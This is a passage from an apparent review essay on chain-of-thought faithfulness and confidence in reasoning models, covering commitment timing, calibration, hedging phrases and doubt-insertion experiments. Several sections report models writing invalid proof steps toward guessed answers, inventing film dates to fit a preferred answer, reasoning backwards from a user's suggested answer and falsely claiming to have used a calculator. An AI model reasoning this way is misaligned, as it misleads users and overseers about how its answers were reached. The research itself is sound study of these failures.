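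On ProsQA, a test of logical planning with invented words, models got almost nothing right without a trace and more than 94% with one. Yet in one example, the logit lens showed a distilled DeepSeek model giving the right answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step. The lens may have been picking up a word the model was about to write rather than a conclusion it had reached. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) therefore separates these two signals.

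*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises a related objection to Boppana and colleagues. A model may contain enough information for a probe to predict its eventual answer while it still prefers another. On problems that involve carrying digits, the model's preferred answer changed during the trace and usually settled on the correct one only near the end. The objection applies less to forced answering, which measures the model's own preference and gave similar results.

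A model's preference for an answer can change later in its reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* therefore identifies commitment in hindsight, as the point after which the final answer always remains the preferred one. A rule that used only the trace so far often placed commitment too early.

### Guesses written up as proofs

When a model's written argument plainly fails to support its answer, the text can be more direct evidence that the model was arguing toward an answer it had already chosen. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. In the attempts that ended in the right answer, they looked for obviously invalid steps that the answer depended on and that the model never acknowledged. A language model screened the steps,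 and a researcher reviewed the cases it flagged.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, writes that n = 1 works, then tries one set of values for n = 2, which fails. After testing only that case, it writes that "after careful examination of the constraints" there are no solutions for any n from 2 upwards, which is correct.

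A real proof takes only a few lines. When n is 3 or more, the equation forces a, b and c all to be even, so any solution could be halved forever, which is impossible for whole numbers. When n = 2, the same argument works with division by 3.

The researchers confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct answers, in 5 of 114 when it used extended thinking, and in 2 of DeepSeek-R1's 172. When a newer model was the judge, the counts were 24, 26 and 17, so the rates are uncertain. With either judge, the models trained to reason took shortcuts in a smaller share of their correct answers than the others did.

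A model might have memorized a published answer without its proof. To reduce that possibility, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude problems from the 2024 exam, which was set after its training data ended. They confirmed 14 cases among 91 correct attempts, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

They also had Claude try the 13 original problems twice more. Of the 26 new attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, and 5 of those were right, compared with 8 of the 9 without one. The main counts leave out wrong answers, so they probably miss many of the speculative proofs.

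In a separate chat, Claude flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed bad steps as obviously invalid, compared with 88 of the 1,240 other steps. As with the reread Serra trace, this doesn't show that it noticed the flaw while writing. A shortcut also doesn't show when the model chose its answer, since it may have guessed the answer during that step.

### Facts that change to fit the answer

In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They looked for pairs in which a model mostly gave the same answer to both questions, and that answer matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking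 budget on 0.04%.

One case resembles the Serra question. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, which of the films *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran* came later. When asked whether *Taal* was later, it said yes in all 25 attempts. When asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was later, it said yes in 23 of 25. It consistently and correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but dated *Puratchikkaaran* earlier or later than that, whichever a "yes" required. For example, it gave 1990 in one trace and 2013 in another.

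When the researchers asked for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* directly, without extended thinking, the model replied that it had no specific information. With extended thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. In the comparisons, uncertainty about the dates appeared in 32% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers.

More thinking made such arguments slightly more common. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude gave no definite answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the number of contradictory pairs rose from two to nine. About 80% of those pairs involved a question that Claude had sometimes left open with the smaller budget. There were few such pairs, but they suggest that the model was inventing reasons where it lacked information.

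The model may still have invented the date before settling on an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording could lead a model to recall different facts and then base its answer on them. They found some evidence against this in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe on its hidden states, read before any reasoning, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often it said yes to different types of question, so a lean towards yes was already partly in place. But this was the best result from many layers and positions, and a lean on a type of question does not show that the model had settled on an answer to a particular question.

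### Working backwards from a suggested answer

It is easier to tell whether a model's reasoning led to its answer or the answer came first when researchers supply the answer themselves, because they can then change it. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 while tracing computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method maps how features, internal patterns that correspond to words or concepts, contribute to each token.

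Researchers gave a language model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. When the researchers traced its computation, they found that it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, so it had derived the intermediate step from the answer that step was meant to support.

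Two further tests support this. When the researchers suppressed features along this path, a number beginning with 8 became less likely. When they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a similar problem with a square root that the model could calculate, it got the root right whatever the user suggested.

When no answer was suggested, the model still made up a value for the cosine. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. A model that lacks a value can therefore simply guess it, as well as reason backward from an answer.

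This is the clearest causal evidence of a model fitting a step to an answer, but it comes from a few hand-picked prompts and one small model. The tracing captures only part of the computation and doesn't show why the model used the suggestion. The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial.

### Applying this to a missing fact

Early commitment seems common on easy multiple-choice questions, where the early answer is usually right. Clear cases of a model arguing for an unsupported answer are much rarer in reasoning models, but the tests detect only glaring ones. For instance, the test with reversed questions misses a model that invents one date and uses it consistently.

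The main results also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may settle early on more questions because they can answer more of them without reasoning first, which would not in itself make their reasoning less honest. Outside researchers can only partly check this, because probes and forced answering need access that companies seldom give to their leading models.

Multiple choice also differs from the Serra question in that the model is given four candidate answers before the trace begins, whereas a model asked for a year has to produce one. The model may have used some of the biographical reasoning to arrive at a year, even if the later steps only justified it.

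To help find out whether the model settled on its answer first, researchers could run the Serra question several times, suggesting a different year each time. If the model dated Serra's first thrown-lead works to 1961 when they suggested 1961, and to 1966 when they suggested 1966, it would be fitting its facts to the answer. This would show that it can reason backwards about a date it doesn't know. To learn whether it did so in the original trace, where nobody suggested a year, they would also need to make it answer before the first biographical step and see whether the answer is already 1961.

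## Do written hedges track mistakes or internal confidence?

In the Serra trace, the model wrote that 1961 was "most plausible" and gave a confidence of 75%. The date is wrong, but 75% could still have matched the model's internal confidence. It could also have differed from that confidence even if the date were right. Testing a hedge against correctness is therefore separate from testing it against internal confidence. Most researchers have tested hedges against correctness, which requires only an answer key.

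### When a trace contains no hedges

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) counted hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and checking phrases, such as "let me check" and "substitute back", in reasoning traces. Its hedge-to-verify ratio is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checking phrases. A trace with six hedges scores 6/3, or 2, if it has two checking phrases, and 6/6, or 1, if it has five. The ratio counts each check against the hedges, whether or not the check settled a doubt.

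Different models hedge in different words, so the researchers made a list of hedging phrases for each model. They started each list with words that several language models had suggested, then searched 90 of that model's traces for phrases with similar meanings. They didn't need to know which traces had ended in a right answer.

They tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 5,455 traces. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of these ended in the right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces, so traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. A hedge is therefore a poor sign that an answer is wrong, though an answer reached without hedging is probably right. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that most spontaneous self-corrections came in reasoning that had not gone wrong.

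Pandey and colleagues argue that the true accuracy of traces without hedges is 99.4%. They re-examined the 54 traces marked wrong and attributed 46 of them to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. But they didn't re-examine the 1,330 marked right, some of which may have matched a faulty key. They also didn't correct the accuracy of traces with hedges, so the uncorrected 96.1% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

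The rule's usefulness depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53% of its traces, and 98% of those were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only seven traces without a hedge, and four of those were right. For these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out some hedges.

The ratio ranked answers by how likely they were to be right with an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as the model's stated confidence (0.745). Combining the two gave 0.790, but combining stated confidence with the length of the trace gave 0.775, and the difference was not statistically significant. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread, gave 0.741 and took about ten times as much computation.

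The result for length suggests that the ratio succeeds partly because hard questions produce long traces, which have more room for hedges. As with many of the probes, the comparison pools different questions, so it doesn't show that a model hedges more in failed attempts at a question than in successful attempts at the same question. This may not matter to someone deciding which answers to double-check, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular "maybe" marks a mistake.

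### Stated confidence after a long trace

A hedge such as "maybe" isn't numerical, so many researchers ask the model to rate its confidence after it finishes reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruction-following models from the same four families. Each model reasoned about the question and then about its confidence, then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and test, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

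On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, a DeepSeek distilled model and its Qwen2.5 counterpart were right about equally often, 73% and 72% of the time, but the distilled model's calibration error was 0.042 and the Qwen model's was 0.129. The Qwen model rated its confidence at about 85% or 95% on more than four fifths of the questions. The distilled model used a wider range but seldom went below 55%. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, differed much less, at 0.782 and 0.769, so most of the improvement in calibration came from a more accurate overall level of confidence.

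Two details weaken the headline count. The main tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, to the third decimal on every test, which looks like a copying error. Three of the reasoning models also rarely assessed their own confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence prompting them to do so. The results show what these models can express when prompted, which may be more than they would express unprompted.

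Yoon and colleagues also cut the traces off at ten points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as the traces went on, but the instruction-following models' calibration did not. When the researchers gave instruction-following models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning to imitate, their calibration improved too. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This suggests that writing out the exploration helps, whether or not the model has had special training.

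Removing hedges such as "I think" from the distilled model's traces raised its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.109, but also raised its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges seem to have lowered the model's confidence without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used the same distilled model and varied how much it could write before stating its confidence. If the model began to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On 270 questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when the model answered immediately, about 0.80 after a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 at best.

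The effect appeared even on factual questions, where reasoning barely improved accuracy. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. A trace can therefore make stated confidence more informative without helping the model recall more. The model was still overconfident. Across all the questions, its confidence averaged about 80% when its answer was wrong and about 95% when it was right.

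More reasoning does not always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues also used "Wait" to extend traces that had already ended naturally, and this did not reliably help. Mei and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the science questions in GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, it raised accuracy slightly but raised calibration error much more, because the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

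These findings are compatible. A model that does some reasoning, rather than none, can write down rival answers and take them into account when it rates its confidence. After that, further reasoning about a missing fact may only add arguments for the answer the model already favors, as in the trace about John Mylopoulos, where the model invented a list of fellows.

### A second reading of the trace

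The second reading that cut confidence in the Serra answer from 75% to 20% came from a larger experiment. Mei and colleagues had o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reread traces under three sets of instructions. They asked the model to reason about its uncertainty in the neutral version, to find flaws in a stricter version, and to find flaws without seeing the original confidence rating in the strictest.

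Averaged over the models, the neutral version slightly increased calibration error. Asking for flaws reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA, although the strictest version slightly increased the error on StrategyQA, where the models were more often right. Among individual models, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened for Claude, which had been the best calibrated before the second reading and became more overconfident after it.

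Calibration error can fall even if the second reading doesn't find the mistakes. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 85% confidence has a calibration error of 0.45. If rereading lowers every rating to 45%, the error drops to 0.05, but the ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would show whether confidence fell further on wrong answers than on right ones, but the study's calibration measures don't. The neutral instructions failed, which is a reason to suspect that much of the benefit came from a general push towards caution.

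### Comparing the tone of each step with internal confidence

Checking whether hedges track internal confidence requires a way to measure that confidence, but no answer key. Gani and colleagues applied three such measures to seven models and scored each reasoning step by how closely its decisiveness (D) matched its internal confidence (C), using F = 1 − |D − C|.

The choice of confidence measure can change whether a step's wording appears to understate or overstate the model's confidence. Suppose a step says that Serra was "probably" in his early twenties, and its decisiveness is 0.69. If one measure puts internal confidence at 0.85, the step scores 0.84 and its wording understates the model's confidence. If another measure puts it at 0.40, the step scores 0.71 and the same wording overstates it.

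One measure, RCC, uses hidden states to pick out the words in a step that are most closely related to the preceding step, then averages the probabilities the model gave those words. It mixes this average with a running value from earlier in the trace, weighting the new step at 40% and the running value at 60%, which reduces the effect of a sudden doubt. For example, if the running value is 0.90 and the new step's average is 0.50, the result is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74.

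DeepConf computes confidence at each position from the five most probable next tokens. It averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities, divides by 8, and caps the result at 1. Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the other four then have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. If the leading token has a probability of 96% and the others have 1% each, the average is about 3.69 and the confidence is 0.46.

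A DeepConf confidence of 0.46 is odd for a model that is 96% sure of its next word. The researchers chose the divisor of 8 to fit the range of values in early tests. With a divisor of 4, the same prediction would have a confidence of 0.92, and a flat assertion with a decisiveness of 1 would score 0.92 for faithfulness instead of 0.46. DeepConf may still be useful for comparing traces, but the size of the gap between it and decisiveness depends partly on an arbitrary scale.

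The sampling measure compares a step with ten new continuations. It comes closest of the three to testing content, because rephrasing a claim doesn't count against it. It can still go wrong when a continuation takes up a different part of the problem, and a step such as "Wait, let me think" makes no claim to compare. To save computing, the researchers measured at most twenty steps per trace.

### Tone, accuracy and internal confidence can all differ

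The main comparison used a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B. The five tests were AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from many fields), Humanity's Last Exam, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning in ordinary language). The table gives averages for some of these tests.

| Model and test | Answers right | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
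|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, LegalBench | 76.2% | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

The DeepSeek model's reasoning sounded as confident on an exam where the model got 6% right as on one where it got 76% right. QwQ's reasoning sounded less confident on the harder exam, but its confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Decisiveness, the measure of how confident the reasoning sounds, is averaged over all the steps, and many steps in a failed solution may be correct, so it shouldn't fall all the way to 11% as QwQ's accuracy did. Even so, a reader couldn't have guessed from the tone of these traces how often the answers were wrong.

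When the models' wording was compared with their internal confidence, as measured by RCC and DeepConf, the opposite problem was more common: they sounded less sure than they were. Matching internal confidence can conflict with tracking mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ's decisiveness would have to rise from 0.545 to 0.820 to match RCC, which would make it sound far more certain about answers that were nearly always wrong. In such a case, the reader is better served by a hedge that understates the model's internal confidence.

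Gani and colleagues summarized faithfulness over a whole test by sorting the traces by internal confidence, dividing them into equal-sized groups, and giving more weight to groups that covered a wider range of confidence. This avoids penalizing a model for levels of confidence it never has. The two models scored between about 0.65 and 0.79, which the researchers call moderate.

A model can score well while always sounding equally decisive, as it can on Yona and colleagues' 2024 score. If its internal confidence were spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 across traces and constant within each one, a fixed decisiveness of 0.75 would score about 0.93. Real confidence varies from step to step, which makes high scores harder to reach.

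Correlations show more directly whether the more decisive steps are also the more confident ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence across steps was 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for sampling. Wording alone may explain part of DeepConf's higher figure. DeepConf reads token probabilities, and a hedge can itself spread these out, because "it may be that" leaves open more ways to continue a sentence than "therefore x =" does.

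### Training that made models sound less sure

Gani and colleagues also compared two small instruction-following models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell lists the original model's value first, then the fine-tuned model's.

| Model and test | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
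| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |

The fine-tuned models wrote much more hesitation and self-questioning, and their decisiveness fell sharply in every case, but their internal confidence stayed high. For Llama on SuperGPQA, the faithfulness score by RCC dropped from 0.821 to 0.529.

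Imitation is a likely cause. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" in the original traces, there may have been a reason for it. A smaller model trained on those traces learns where such words usually appear, and can reproduce them even when its internal confidence is high.

This finding is limited because RCC and DeepConf both rely on token probabilities. A model that has learned to write "let me double-check" after every result can assign those words high probability even when its confidence in the result is low. The sampling measure might have detected this, but the comparison doesn't include that measure.

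Questions also get low decisiveness scores. The researchers gave the language model that scored decisiveness a set of rated examples, in which "Are you open to changing your view?" and the question after it got a joint rating of 0.011. If "Is that right?" gets a similar rating, a trace full of such questions will have a low average even if every claim in it is firm. The model's scores also correlated less with people's scores on long texts (0.63) than on short ones (0.88).

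Training on another model's traces doesn't always have this effect either. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained to reason, had a faithfulness score of 0.546 on Humanity's Last Exam, measured using DeepConf. The DeepSeek distilled model, built from the same base, scored 0.785. Distillation made its tone more decisive and lowered its token-level confidence, which brought tone and confidence closer together. Faithfulness seems to depend on the particular traces and training method, so low scores can't be attributed to reasoning training in general.

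Prompting the models to express their confidence hardly changed their faithfulness scores, although accuracy often rose. One prompt told the models to express their degree of confidence in the reasoning trace, based only on their own perception. A longer prompt added that the model had precise awareness of its internal uncertainty, and listed phrases with the probabilities they should convey, such as 0.92 for "almost certain". In earlier work, similar prompts had made models without reasoning training more faithful. On AIME, the longer prompt raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 62.8% to 77.2%, but its decisiveness only from 0.834 to 0.852. The prompts evidently affected how the models worked on the problems more than how they described their confidence.

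### Is there one inner confidence to report?

Asking whether a hedge is faithful assumes that the model has a definite uncertainty for the hedge to report. Because their measures gave conflicting results on the same traces, Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal.

Measures of a model's confidence may disagree simply because some of them are poor. Podolak and Verma consider whether a model can put a hidden state of belief into words, or whether reliable confidence exists only after the model has written out alternatives and can assess them. They favour the second explanation because stated confidence was almost uninformative when the model couldn't reason first.

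In support, they gave the reasoning traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict the answer. The spread of its predictions detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, almost equal to the 0.851 of DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The text of the traces therefore contained information about as useful for detecting errors as the stated confidence, whatever that confidence was based on.

This doesn't rule out a hidden source, because if an internal doubt causes the model to write down alternatives, a reader of the text will detect the doubt too. GPT-4o-mini may also have known some of the answers. The two scores correlated at only 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently despite being equally accurate overall. On factual questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 before any reasoning, which is weak but clearly better than chance. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments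 on Gemma, swapping one hidden state changed the stated confidence, which is further evidence that there is internal confidence to read.

The experiment does show a gap between having uncertainty and being able to state it. The spread among ten immediate answers from the same DeepSeek model, measured by semantic entropy, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The percentage the model gave with a single immediate answer conveyed almost none of that uncertainty.

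Yona and colleagues (2026) define faithful uncertainty in terms of that spread. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. This defines internal confidence by how the model tends to behave, so nobody has to find a feeling of doubt in its hidden states. A model could in principle meet this standard even if it can't tell whether its beliefs are true. If it confidently repeats a false belief, Yona and colleagues call that an honest mistake, which only more knowledge can correct.

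The definition works well for short answers, but in a reasoning trace, "asked again" can mean restarting from the beginning or from a later step. If researchers reran the Serra question from the beginning, the answers might range over a dozen years. If they restarted just after the step that places the commission in Serra's early twenties, nearly every run might give 1961. Internal confidence in 1961 would then be low by the first test and high by the second. Both measurements would be correct, but the trace's hedge that 1961 is "most plausible" can't match both.

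So the idea of inner confidence still holds, but a hedge has to be compared with the model's confidence in a particular claim, given what the model is assuming at that point. A model may be sure that a step follows from the last one, unsure of an assumption made ten steps earlier, and committed to an answer throughout. This may be one reason second thoughts in Boppana and colleagues' traces did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. For a user who sees only the final answer, the relevant spread of answers is the one from the start of the reasoning, because the user hasn't agreed to any of the assumptions made after that.

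### What "very likely" means

A model's hedges could be useful even if they don't mean what people take them to mean, as long as the model uses them consistently. A reader could learn, for example, that a certain model writes "perhaps" when it is 80% sure.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured each model's internal confidence by repeated sampling, then averaged it over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences on one dataset, and its confidence in them was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the phrase's value for that model and dataset would be 0.7.

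These values predicted internal confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, when the questions came from the same dataset. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. For many of the models, phrases had higher values on datasets where the model was more often right, so "probably" could go with much higher confidence on an easy test than on a hard one.

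Within a dataset, different phrases had similar values. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they typically varied by 8% of their average, or about 0.06 if the average were 0.8. Confidence is easier to predict with little error when all the phrases mean nearly the same thing, so this model's good consistency results don't show that its word choice is precise.

Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to another, but most of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The choice between, say, "likely" and "possibly" was much less consistent. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the average correlation between the orderings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

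This fits Pandey and colleagues' finding that the absence of hedges was the most informative feature of a trace. However, Liu and Cohan studied final answers and allowed at most one hedge per sentence. A sentence in a reasoning trace may contain several, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me double-check" don't correspond to any obvious probability.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' use of probability phrases with people's in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They took the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions from earlier psychology research, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. For each model, they worked out which probabilities for the expressions would best predict whether its answers were right. The table gives some results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions.

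| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

People take "almost certain" and "very likely" to be much stronger than "I think", but in GPT-4o's answers, "I think" was the better sign that the answer was right. A reader who relied on the ordinary meanings would have trusted the wrong answers more. On the school maths test GSM8K, ranking GPT-4o's answers by the confidence people assign to these phrases gave an AUROC of about 0.41, worse than chance. Using fitted values instead raised it to about 0.6.

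The values for individual phrases are unreliable. The value of 0.000 for "likely" implies that every answer containing it was wrong, which is hard to believe. The researchers fitted the values on only 300 questions from each dataset, so a handful of answers could give a rare phrase an extreme value. To make the estimates more stable, they pulled the values of similar phrases towards each other, but by default they judged similarity by overlapping three-part sequences in the text. If those are sequences of letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as very similar.

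The fitted values also measure correctness, so they can't show how confident GPT-4o was internally when it wrote "very likely". It may have been highly confident and often wrong, in which case the phrase accurately reported misplaced confidence. It may also have used the phrase by default, whatever its confidence. Distinguishing these cases would require both the answer key and repeated sampling of the same answers, as in Liu and Cohan's study.

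## Experiments that add or remove doubt in the reasoning

To test whether writing down a doubt changes a model's answer, researchers add doubts to its reasoning or remove them, because comparing hedges with mistakes or with the model's internal confidence doesn't show this. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a model can often fix a mistake by going over its work.

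### Adding a doubt to a failed trace

Kim and colleagues, who theorize that doubt has no effect unless the model writes it down, worked with the base models Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. Such models rarely question their own work. GPT-5, acting as judge, found 22 traces in which the 8B base model corrected itself and reached the right answer, compared with 755 for the version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason.

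The researchers collected every failed attempt from eight tries at each problem in three mathematics tests. They cut the reasoning in each one after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue from there four times. In some runs they first inserted a short phrase, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." None of the phrases pointed to a particular mistake, but about 15% of the failed attempts went on to reach the right answer.

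Some of these traces would have recovered anyway. If the mistake came halfway through a trace and the cut was at 20%, the model hadn't made it yet and might avoid it the second time. The control runs therefore resumed from the same cuts with nothing inserted. Recovery became rarer in both groups as the cut moved later, but it fell fastest in the control group, where the recovery rate was close to zero at 90%. By then most traces presumably contained their mistake, and the model didn't correct it when it resumed with nothing inserted.

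This control accounts for lucky restarts but not for the effect of an interruption. At 90%, the model would otherwise be about to state its answer, so almost any sentence that delays this gives it more room to work. Runs with a neutral sentence inserted would have separated this effect from the effect of what the phrases say. Comparing the phrases partly makes up for the missing runs. "Wait, let me double-check" only announces a check, and its results differed little from those of "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", which only admits doubt. An explicit admission of doubt therefore doesn't seem necessary, and both kinds of phrase probably lead the model to check its work.

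The experiment also used the phrase only on failures, where it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems right. Recovering 15% of the failures would add 7.5 right answers, but the gain would disappear if the phrase also made the model abandon 15% of its right answers.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started with reasoning traces that had ended correctly. They disturbed each trace, for example by adding a wrong step or the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning, and counted how often a model still got most of eight continuations right. On logic problems, they also tried adding "Wait" after the disturbance. This raised the success rate most, by 20.5 percentage points, when the model had been led onto an unrelated topic early in the trace. After a wrong step, the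 gain was less than one point, though the models usually recovered without help. After a correct step written by another model, "Wait" made almost no difference. This suggests that adding "Wait" does little harm to sound reasoning, but every model in the study could already solve these problems, and a model near the limit of its ability might give up a right answer more easily.

### An alarm that is usually false

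Unlike the researchers, a model that writes "wait" on its own doesn't know which traces failed. Kim and colleagues looked at points where four reasoning models had expressed doubt without any visible error. They gave GPT-5 the reasoning up to each point, along with the correct answer, and asked whether the model was on a wrong path. The share of doubts that GPT-5 judged justified ranged from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for a distilled 7B DeepSeek model, and averaged 24.4%, as mentioned earlier.

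Judging the researchers' reply that an unreliable warning is better than none requires knowing how often the reasoning is wrong at a randomly chosen point. If it is wrong at 10% of points, a doubt falls on an error more than twice as often as chance would predict. If it is wrong at 25%, the doubts carry no information about where the errors are, and the model might as well recheck at random. Even random rechecking can be worthwhile if each check takes few tokens. When 24.4% of doubts are warranted, a model makes about four checks for each warranted one, so at 200 tokens a check it uses about 800 tokens per real error, whether or not the check finds it.

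One expression of doubt can also make others more likely. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted one "wait" into a small DeepSeek model's responses that had contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. Earlier doubt may therefore cause some of the later doubt in a long trace.

### Training on traces without hedges

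To remove doubt more thoroughly, Kim and colleagues told five models to reason without expressing any. They then trained each model on 800 of its own resulting traces, all with right answers, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME24, the 2024 edition of the competition.

| Model | Before training | After training | Fewer problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
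| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

All five scores fell, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the training did nothing. But a drop of two problems is no larger than the swings the same models showed without training when only the sampling settings changed.

The largest drop may be misleading for the same reason. The table uses the untrained models' results at their best settings. For the 32B model, that was 24 problems solved, but it solved only 15 at temperature zero, where a model always writes its most probable token. In a related experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the trained models only at temperature zero. If they did so here too, the fair comparison for the 32B model is 15 problems before training and 13 after.

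In that related experiment, the researchers trained models on 800 traces full of doubt, averaging 77 uses of "wait" each. Scores rose by as much as 2.6 times for three Qwen models but fell substantially for others with similar starting scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how likely each model already was to produce words such as "wait". However, the traces came from stronger reasoning models, so the trained models also learned longer solutions and different methods from them.

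### A teacher that has seen the solution

Some training methods remove doubt as a side effect. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, is given a problem with its worked solution. Another copy, the student, is given only the problem and learns to write what the teacher would write. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how the solution changes the teacher's writing. They used the distilled 7B DeepSeek model and 100 problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and counted how often ten words appeared, including "wait", "maybe", "might" and "check". The last column below divides their counts by response length.

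| What the model saw besides the problem | Answers right | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
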